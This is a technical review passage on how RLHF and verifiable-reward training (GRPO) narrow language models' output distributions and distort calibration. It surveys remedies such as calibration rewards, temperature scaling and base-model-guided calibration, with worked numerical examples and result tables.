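Stated confidence is a poor way to look for the information that survives tuning. Christiano had guessed that an RLHF model would state its uncertainty about as well as the pretrained model, or modestly better after careful training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead found that the ECE of stated percentages was higher in the tuned chat model than in the base model for all six pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.17 to 0.41. The other five base models already had ECEs of 0.35 to 0.52, so a bad stated percentage doesn't show that the information is missing. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had found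 stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in RLHF models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer test covers every option, including the wrong ones.

Stated confidence can also improve with training. Leng and colleagues applied a DPO version of their first fix to a Mistral 7B model. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Either the model already had information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect, or the extra training taught it to detect them.

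The strongest evidence of a real loss comes from text prediction. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with RLHF versions on nine collections of text, from Wikipedia and news to conversations with assistants. The RLHF models predicted the text worse in every collection, even in conversations similar to those in alignment training. They generally still predicted worse after the researchers fine-tuned every model on each type of text, so the ability was not trivial to recover, although longer training might have closed the gap.

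Overconfidence could still explain the higher loss, so they also ran a test that ignores the size of the probabilities. The models had to predict the last word of a story passage, and the score was the average number of wrong tokens ranked above the right one. This rose from 7.6 in the base version of Llama 2 7B to 10.0 in the chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B model. Dividing all the logits by a temperature would leave these rankings unchanged, so a change in the scale of the logits can't explain the chat models' worse scores.

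It is harder to say what they had lost. A model trained to give helpful replies may rank words by how well they would serve as a reply, which is a poor guide to how a novelist ends a passage. The probabilities would again have changed meaning, and this time the change would also affect the order of the tokens. The test also provides little evidence about factual knowledge, and the chat models it covers are from 2023.

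Probes read a model's hidden states, so they don't depend on its output probabilities. Li and colleagues trained linear predictors on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version to guess tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The base model's states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's states predicted the base model's text. The team suggests that the RLHF model may hold only a subset of the base model's information. But RLHF text is more predictable, which could produce the same asymmetry. A probe that predicted whether an answer was right would be more relevant to calibration.

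Li and colleagues argue that some trade-off is unavoidable in a network of fixed size. To write a long, coherent response, a model needs to predict what it will write later, but to model text in general, it has to preserve the uncertainty in what other people write. The team sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found signs of such planning. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's responses to a prompt. These shared phrases tended to come in the same order, like headings in an outline.

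Their own measurements suggest that the two needs conflict less than this implies. When the RLHF models continued their own text, the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models spread non-negligible probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The extreme narrowing therefore depends on whose text the model is continuing, so a network could in principle be predictable when generating text but still uncertain when predicting text written by people.

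## Does training on checkable answers narrow the distribution in the same way?

Training on checkable answers also narrows the output distribution, often until one token has nearly all the probability at most positions. This happens mostly because training reinforces responses that the model already produces often, even though every correct response receives the same reward. Researchers still dispute whether this training adds abilities or only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

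### How RLVR and GRPO work

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response by comparing the final answer with an answer key, running tests on code or checking a proof. It usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites such automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

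RLVR trains ability more than preferences, since no rater judges the response. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists instruction-following among the tasks that RLVR covers, and most models now go through both RLVR and preference training. RLVR comes after DPO in Olmo 3 and before RLHF in Rufus-Air, so the final probabilities of such models reflect both kinds of training.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of responses, perhaps eight, and the program scores them. GRPO then computes each response's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations:

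A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. A success therefore counts for more on a problem that the model usually fails. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a response with a negative one, even tokens that belong to a useful step in a wrong solution. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out. The same happens if all eight succeed.

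Sampling is slow, so training programs often make several updates from the same responses. To keep the updates small, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Once that ratio rises above a limit, say 1.2, in a good response, or falls below one, say 0.8, in a bad response, the token stops contributing to the update. A token that started at 0.80 reaches the upper limit at 0.96, but one that started at 0.01 reaches it at only 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when the rewards are random.

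GRPO originally included a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, but many reasoning recipes drop it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because it often has a negligible or counterproductive effect on reasoning tasks. The penalty is also less necessary because an answer key is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. As with RLHF, a very weak penalty would hardly restrain the model.

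### Why entropy falls during RLVR

Without an entropy term, any split of probability among correct responses earns the same average reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that every optimal model in this setting puts all its probability on a single correct response. As with RLHF, the collapse onto one response has to come from the training updates.

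In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that random sampling is one cause. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and sampling in one training step moves the first to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal chance. Its average probability stays at 0.7, but the entropy goes from 0.61 nats to either 0.50 or 0.67, an average of 0.59. A single step can raise entropy, but over many steps the losses outweigh the gains. This would explain why nearly every run in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

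A more systematic cause of narrowing is that models tend to be right where they are already confident. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. The logit change is proportional to the token's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards a likely token or punishes an unlikely one, and it rises in the opposite cases.

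In the three-answer model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, giving one sample of the first answer an advantage of 1 and taking a step of size 1 lowers entropy from 0.83 to 0.68 nats. The same reward for a sample of the third answer raises entropy to 1.07. But the model samples the first answer seven times as often, and in practice the more probable answer is also more often right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which is why entropy kept falling.

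They also fitted a formula that links entropy H to the score R on held-out problems:

R = −a eᴴ + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Suppose a is 1, b is 1.6 and the model starts with an entropy of 0.3 nats. The formula gives a score of 25% at the start, 52% when entropy has fallen to 0.08, and a maximum of 60% when entropy reaches zero. On this account, a model improves by losing entropy, so it can't improve further once its entropy is zero.

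According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the paper (2025), the study covered eleven models and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%.

The close fit doesn't establish that falling entropy causes the gains, since any run that becomes both more accurate and more certain would produce a similar curve. Cui and colleagues also developed two methods that were exceptions to the pattern. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, and Clip-Cov leaves some of those tokens out of the update. They report on the *Recipe* page (2025) of the documentation for verl, a training library, that KL-Cov kept entropy more than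 ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. For a 32B Qwen2.5 model, the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For the 7B model, the gains were only about two points.

More entropy doesn't reliably help, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several such methods and found that their accuracy rankings did not match their entropy rankings. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7B model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

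### Training can also collapse with rising entropy

YSS, Ren and colleagues described what looks like the reverse problem in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (November 2026). They trained 4B Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics and on questions about tables and text, using settings under which training breaks down. In each case, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed, which they define as losing more than half its value within 50 steps.

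They then estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates that would raise it most. Training stayed stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma on MATH-500, the unfiltered run began to collapse at about 500 steps and the run with both filters at about 250. So the first filter's benefit can't come simply from training on less data.

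These findings are compatible with Cui and colleagues' because they concern different failures. In Cui and colleagues' runs, training worked at first, then stalled as the model stopped trying alternatives. YSS and colleagues deliberately chose unstable settings and made four updates from each batch of samples, so later updates used text from an outdated version of the model. The same arithmetic applies in both cases, since rewarding rare tokens or punishing likely ones raises entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) had already described collapse and "entropy explosion" as separate dangers with a productive range between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, reports both problems across successive versions. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

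High entropy can come from useful variety or from incoherent text, so you can't tell from entropy alone whether a training run is healthy. Training can also become unstable even with a method that protects entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model trained with one such method, Clip-Cov, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

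### Does RLVR only sharpen the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 32B parameters on mathematics, and related models on programming and visual problems. The RLVR models did better with one sample, but the models they were trained from overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

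Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The base model could also solve almost every contest problem that the RLVR model solved, and it gave the RLVR model's responses high probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning raised its whole pass@k curve.

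Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the RLVR model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many samples. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sharpening the base model's distribution could give the benefit of RLVR without training. They raise the probability of each whole response to a power, usually 4, and sample from the rescaled distribution. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with B and then chooses evenly between two endings. The three complete responses have probabilities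 of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives the response that begins with A a probability of 61%. Sampling at temperature 0.25, which uses the same exponent, begins with A only 16% of the time, because it sharpens the choice between A and B without accounting for the later split.

Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the base model finds each. It repeats this ten times per block, which takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B:

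| Method | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO without GRPO's loss of variety over many samples. But low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. Its largest lead over GRPO, nearly 60 points on programming with a Phi-3.5 model, is also weak evidence, because GRPO training on mathematics had lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

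*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this directly and found that sharpening falls well short of RL training on harder problems. On 120 problems from the AIME, a US contest for strong high-school students, GRPO raised Qwen3 4B's one-sample accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpening by power sampling brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR across three models. It also raised the share of long responses that never reached an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

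They then let the base model write each response but substituted the RLVR model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. The substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With them, every response began with "Alright", and forcing that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Using the base model's own top token at the later positions added little, so the gain depended on the RLVR model's choice of token, not just on the switch away from sampling. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule to imitate the RLVR model's self-checking cut accuracy to 4.5%.

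The mixed method also kept more variety than RLVR. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, the RLVR model 3.2 and the mixed method 9.7. The table gives the share of AIME problems solved within k samples.

| Qwen3 4B | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
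| Base with RLVR tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RLVR model's lead over the base model disappears at 256 samples, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture beats the RLVR model at that sample count, so most of the accuracy gain doesn't require the full loss of variety. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95% interval just includes zero. The mixture also runs both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for practical use.

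Other studies report that training gave models abilities the base model lacked. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than usual on varied tasks, kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. Their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many samples they drew. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach it to combine them, including in longer combinations than it had practiced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order can extend the range of problems a model can solve, even when the comparison allows many samples.

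The order of problems matters because GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of eight-sample groups will contain one. Training first on easier problems that build the same skill can raise that probability until the samples include correct solutions to reinforce.

The dispute is partly about degree. A softmax never gives any response zero probability, so a base model can in principle produce any solution, and pass@256 only measures whether it finds a correct one within 256 attempts. A solution with a 0.1% probability per attempt has a 23% chance of appearing in that many. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one in two, it makes little practical difference whether we call this sharpening or a new ability. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues on short GRPO runs with small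 and medium-sized open models. It doesn't support a general limit on RLVR, and they left open whether longer training would overtake the base model.

### What happens to calibration

A reward of 1 or 0 encourages a model to give its best answer every time, so RLVR should make token probabilities overconfident just as RLHF does. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed further were also worse calibrated.

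Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3 8B during GRPO, with its long-reasoning mode off. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, positive calibration error (PCE), counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five mathematics benchmarks, while ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The reported PCE is higher than ECE, which their formula doesn't allow, so the PCE figures are presumably averages over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in those bins but shrank over all answers. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749.

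The long reasoning that RLVR encourages may make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and colleagues reported that reasoning models had better-calibrated stated confidence than comparable models without such reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. A model that has tried other approaches and backtracked has more evidence about its answer when it states its confidence.

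A reasoning model can be better calibrated than other models and still be poorly calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

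### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in 2025, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its confidence c after its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for being right:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

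p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1. Leng and colleagues' reward instead favored stating 0 or 1.

The first term, z, rewards correct answers. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21. With z included, the wrong answer still scores 0, but the honest one averages 0.49. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate accuracy reward for the same reason.

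Accuracy and honesty don't conflict at the optimum, but they can interfere with each other during training. Suppose every response in a GRPO group is wrong, and some state a confidence of 0.9 and others 0.1. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.01, so the cautious responses get positive advantages. GRPO applies those advantages to every token, which reinforces the wrong reasoning along with the low confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that a version of this conflict occurs in overconfident models.

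Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the stated confidence, and applies each only to its own tokens. The confidence target combines the response's correctness with the share of responses in its group that were correct, a less noisy signal. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, using stated confidence.

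| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

On average, RLCR was only slightly less accurate here than GRPO under the same kind of prompt, but on the 2024 AIME it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO and 41.6% for DCPO. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

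DCPO has a theoretical weakness because it penalizes the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group of answers are right, and the model can't tell which ones. Suppose also that each answer's target is the average of the group's accuracy (0.70) and its own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Right answers then have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. The average distance is smallest at 0.85, the more common target, so the penalty favors a stated confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.70. A squared penalty would favor 0.70.

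Finlay and colleagues ask the model for its confidence twice and train both estimates with squared penalties. The target for the first estimate, given before reasoning, is the group's success rate, because the model can only judge the problem at that point. Once it has answered, it can judge its own solution, so the second target is whether that answer is right. For a 7B model, ECE on mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than with the best method that asks only once, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

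Wang and colleagues found that the narrowing caused by earlier training also limits these remedies. When they trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. Pass@1 dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that the model samples, so it has few chances to reinforce low values when the model almost always writes high ones.

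Their fix, CalibSFT, adds a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They then choose examples so that every confidence value appears equally often, and train on a response's reasoning only if its answer was right. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved ECE and AUROC for all five calibration methods they tried, including DCPO, with comparable accuracy across 16 benchmarks.

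## What can restore calibrated probabilities to an aligned model?

Several methods can bring an aligned model's confidence close to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, some without labeled answers. They work less well on free-form answers and long reasoning, and a correction that improves calibration on one kind of question can worsen it on another.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling rescales the model's logits without changing the model itself. A developer takes a set of questions with known answers and picks the temperature τ that gives the correct answers the lowest average log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so this choice favors accurate confidence. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change. The developer can use τ to compute confidence and generate text at another temperature.

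In the earlier RLHF example, no single temperature restores both original probabilities exactly. At β = 0.1, training raised a probability of 0.7 to 0.992 and a probability of 0.9 to 0.99996. The gap between the two answers' logits grew from 0.85 to 4.85 in the first case and from 2.20 to 10.20 in the second. Reversing this takes a temperature of 4.85 / 0.85 = 5.7 in the first case and 10.20 / 2.20 = 4.6 in the second.

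No single temperature recovers both probabilities exactly, but τ = 5 comes close, giving 0.73 and 0.88. The error is larger near certainty, where an original 0.99 comes out as 0.95. One temperature would therefore work fairly well if training had distorted the probabilities in the same way for every kind of question, but the distortion differs from task to task.

### Finding a temperature for each task

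Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four aligned models on one kind of data, then tested those temperatures on a different kind, multiple-choice exam questions. Calibration got worse in two of the four.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts a temperature for a new task from its questions alone. A small network takes the language model's hidden state for each prompt and outputs a temperature, and the average over all prompts is the task's temperature. The network learns from other, labeled tasks by minimizing the log loss that its average temperatures produce on them. The method adds about 0.5% to the running time. A network trained with the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 70B version. But the method still needs labeled tasks for training, and the new task has to resemble them.

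Jin and colleagues suspect that some models have no temperature that suits every task, so their method also changes the weights. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature τ and shift *l*, so that a logit *z* becomes *z*/τ + *l*. The lower level of this "bilevel" training adjusts the weights using log loss on labeled examples. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on other questions, which don't need labels.

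Raising entropy improves an overconfident model's calibration only until its confidence falls to match its accuracy. Nothing in the upper-level objective identifies that point, and the lower level is supposed to keep the model from going past it. The table shows ECE on the exam questions. "Other data" means Alpaca, the instruction dataset described earlier.

| Model | No correction | Temperature, other data | Temperature, exam questions | Bilevel, other data | Bilevel, exam questions |
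| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.253 |

When labeled exam questions were available, plain temperature scaling beat bilevel training on all four models. When only Alpaca data was available, bilevel training did better on three of the four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The Llama and Mistral results varied considerably between training runs, so these figures are less reliable.

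### Using the base model as a guide

Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so their probabilities can replace labels when calibrating an aligned model. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give unlabeled questions to both the aligned model and its base model. They keep the questions on which both models rank the same option first, and choose the temperature for the aligned model that minimizes the average KL(base‖aligned) over those questions. They then use this temperature for every question.

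To see why they leave out questions where the two models favor different answers, suppose the base model gives options A to D probabilities of 55%, 15%, 20% and 10%, while the aligned model puts 99% on B and splits the rest evenly. The base model's 55% is its confidence in A, so it is a poor guide to how often the aligned model is right about B. Changing the temperature also can't lower the aligned model's probability for B to the base model's 15%. B remains its top option at any finite temperature, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives every option 25%. Many such questions would push the fitted temperature too high and leave the aligned model underconfident.

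With two options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the aligned model's choice less than an even share of the probability. Luo and colleagues claim that this holds in general, but it is not always true with four options. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best temperature is infinite exactly when the average of the aligned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average.

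On MMLU, the agreement-only method lowered ECE from 0.24 to 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.13 to 0.08 for Llama 3 70B. Temperature scaling with labels did about as well, at 0.10 and 0.08, though it used only a small set of labeled questions for each subject. The guide can also come from a different model family. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the guide lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

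The 2025 study also tested successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA. ECE was 0.15 after SFT and 0.25 after DPO, and it rose very little after RLVR. The method reduced ECE to between 0.05 and 0.06 in all three versions.

The method assumes that the base model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions where the two models agree, which is doubtful. A calibrated base model's confidence matches its accuracy over all its answers, but its accuracy is probably higher than its confidence when the aligned model gives the same answer. The aligned model is probably less accurate where the two disagree, yet the method applies the same temperature to those questions. These errors have opposite effects, which may be why the overall results are still good.

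Disagreements are also too common to ignore. For the typical model, they made up 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA, a set of math word problems. *SupportCal* therefore includes them at reduced weight. To compute the weight, it divides the base model's probability for the aligned model's choice by the base model's probability for its own top choice, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in several other base models. For example, if the base model gives the aligned model's choice 0.30 and its own choice 0.40, the ratio is 0.75. If the ratio averages 0.60 in the other base models, the question gets a weight of 0.45.

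Across 12 aligned models, average ECE on MedMCQA was 0.32 with no correction, 0.07 with the agreement-only method and 0.05 with the weights. The gain was also small on a tweet sentiment classification task, where ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the answer options requires no second model. It did about as well as the agreement-only method on MathQA, but its ECE on MedMCQA was 0.18.

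### Free-form answers and long reasoning

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of the base model to free-form answers. The aligned model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. On trivia questions, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.17 to 0.03. On three other question-answering datasets, three aligned models had ECEs of 0.36 to 0.60 with their own token probabilities and 0.16 to 0.32 with the base models'. Temperature scaling with labels gave much lower ECEs, between 0.05 and 0.13.

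A second version avoids running the base model for each new answer. Tan and colleagues trained a linear layer to turn the aligned model's final hidden states into the base model's, then applied the base model's output layer. This kept most of the improvement, although they didn't use correct answers to train the linear layer. So for short factual answers, much of the information behind the base model's calibrated confidence seems to remain after alignment training.

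Long reasoning is harder to calibrate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used base models to score the output of five Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, and measured calibration with a version of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
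| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, whole response | 0.22–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Base model, final answer without the reasoning | 0.41–0.66 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.08–0.14 | 0.81–0.85 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the base models tended to give wrong responses higher probability than correct ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest this happens because long reasoning is too unlike what a base model normally predicts, and because the trained model can solve problems the base model can't. On grade-school mathematics, the reasoning models were right about 91% of the time, but the base models gave those models' final answers very low probability when judging them without the reasoning. The experiment didn't test the agreement-only temperature method, so it doesn't undermine that method's results on multiple-choice questions.

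Zollo and colleagues propose calibrating a model by measuring how often two sampled answers agree. The model answers each unlabeled question twice, and a program records whether the answers match. One comparison is noisy, but the match rate across many questions is usable. Suppose 100 answers have token probabilities near 0.9, and the second sample agrees with 62 of them. The program then maps a token probability of 0.9 to a confidence of 0.62. Once the program has learned this mapping, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

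Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC stayed near 0.65. A version that also learned from the model's hidden states, using five responses for some of the questions, raised AUROC to 0.71. Neither version can detect an error that the model makes consistently. The mapping also depends on the data used to fit it. A mapping fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another had an average ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probabilities.

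### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) restore calibration by training the aligned model further (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*). They attribute the model's overconfidence to preference collapse (described earlier), in which a model excessively prefers one response. They argue that this preference carries over to answer options.

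One paper defines a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Below the threshold is the "calibratable" regime, where training can remove the calibration error without lowering accuracy, and above it is the "non-calibratable" regime, where some error must remain. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 55% accuracy could become perfectly calibrated, but one with 65% accuracy could not.

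Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where this threshold lies for a real network. It also can't be a strict mathematical limit, because a model can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The regimes make more sense as a description of fine-tuning in practice, where pushing accuracy too far tends to harm calibration.

Models in the calibratable regime were trained for five epochs on 3,000 labeled multiple-choice questions, with the loss −ln p(correct letter | question). Adding an explicit calibration term made little difference for these models, so the main method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exam questions.

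A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy but moves the model into the non-calibratable regime, so this version adds a calibration penalty. In each round, the training program sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. It then penalizes the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a target that assigns the top option a probability equal to the accuracy in its bin. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same datasets.

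| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

The first version of the fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points and the second by 17 to 23. On a dataset outside the training data, the two were about equally accurate, so the second version's large gain didn't carry over. In direct comparisons of chat responses, models fine-tuned with the first version won against the originals 46% to 62% of the time.

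The difficulty of the training task may explain why these results differ from the evidence that SFT causes overconfidence. These models got many of the exam questions wrong, so training penalized high confidence. Training on the easier task in He and colleagues' experiment may not have done so.

The improvement may also be fragile. Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, retested the first version on the same four models. After training on exam questions, it had an ECE of about 0.24 on every model, which was worse than no correction for three of them. It also raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, more than in the original study. The training settings differed, and the models may have been trained past the point where calibration was best.

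### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence requires no access to its probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues had early success with well-designed prompts, which made this approach look like an easy substitute for repairing the probabilities.

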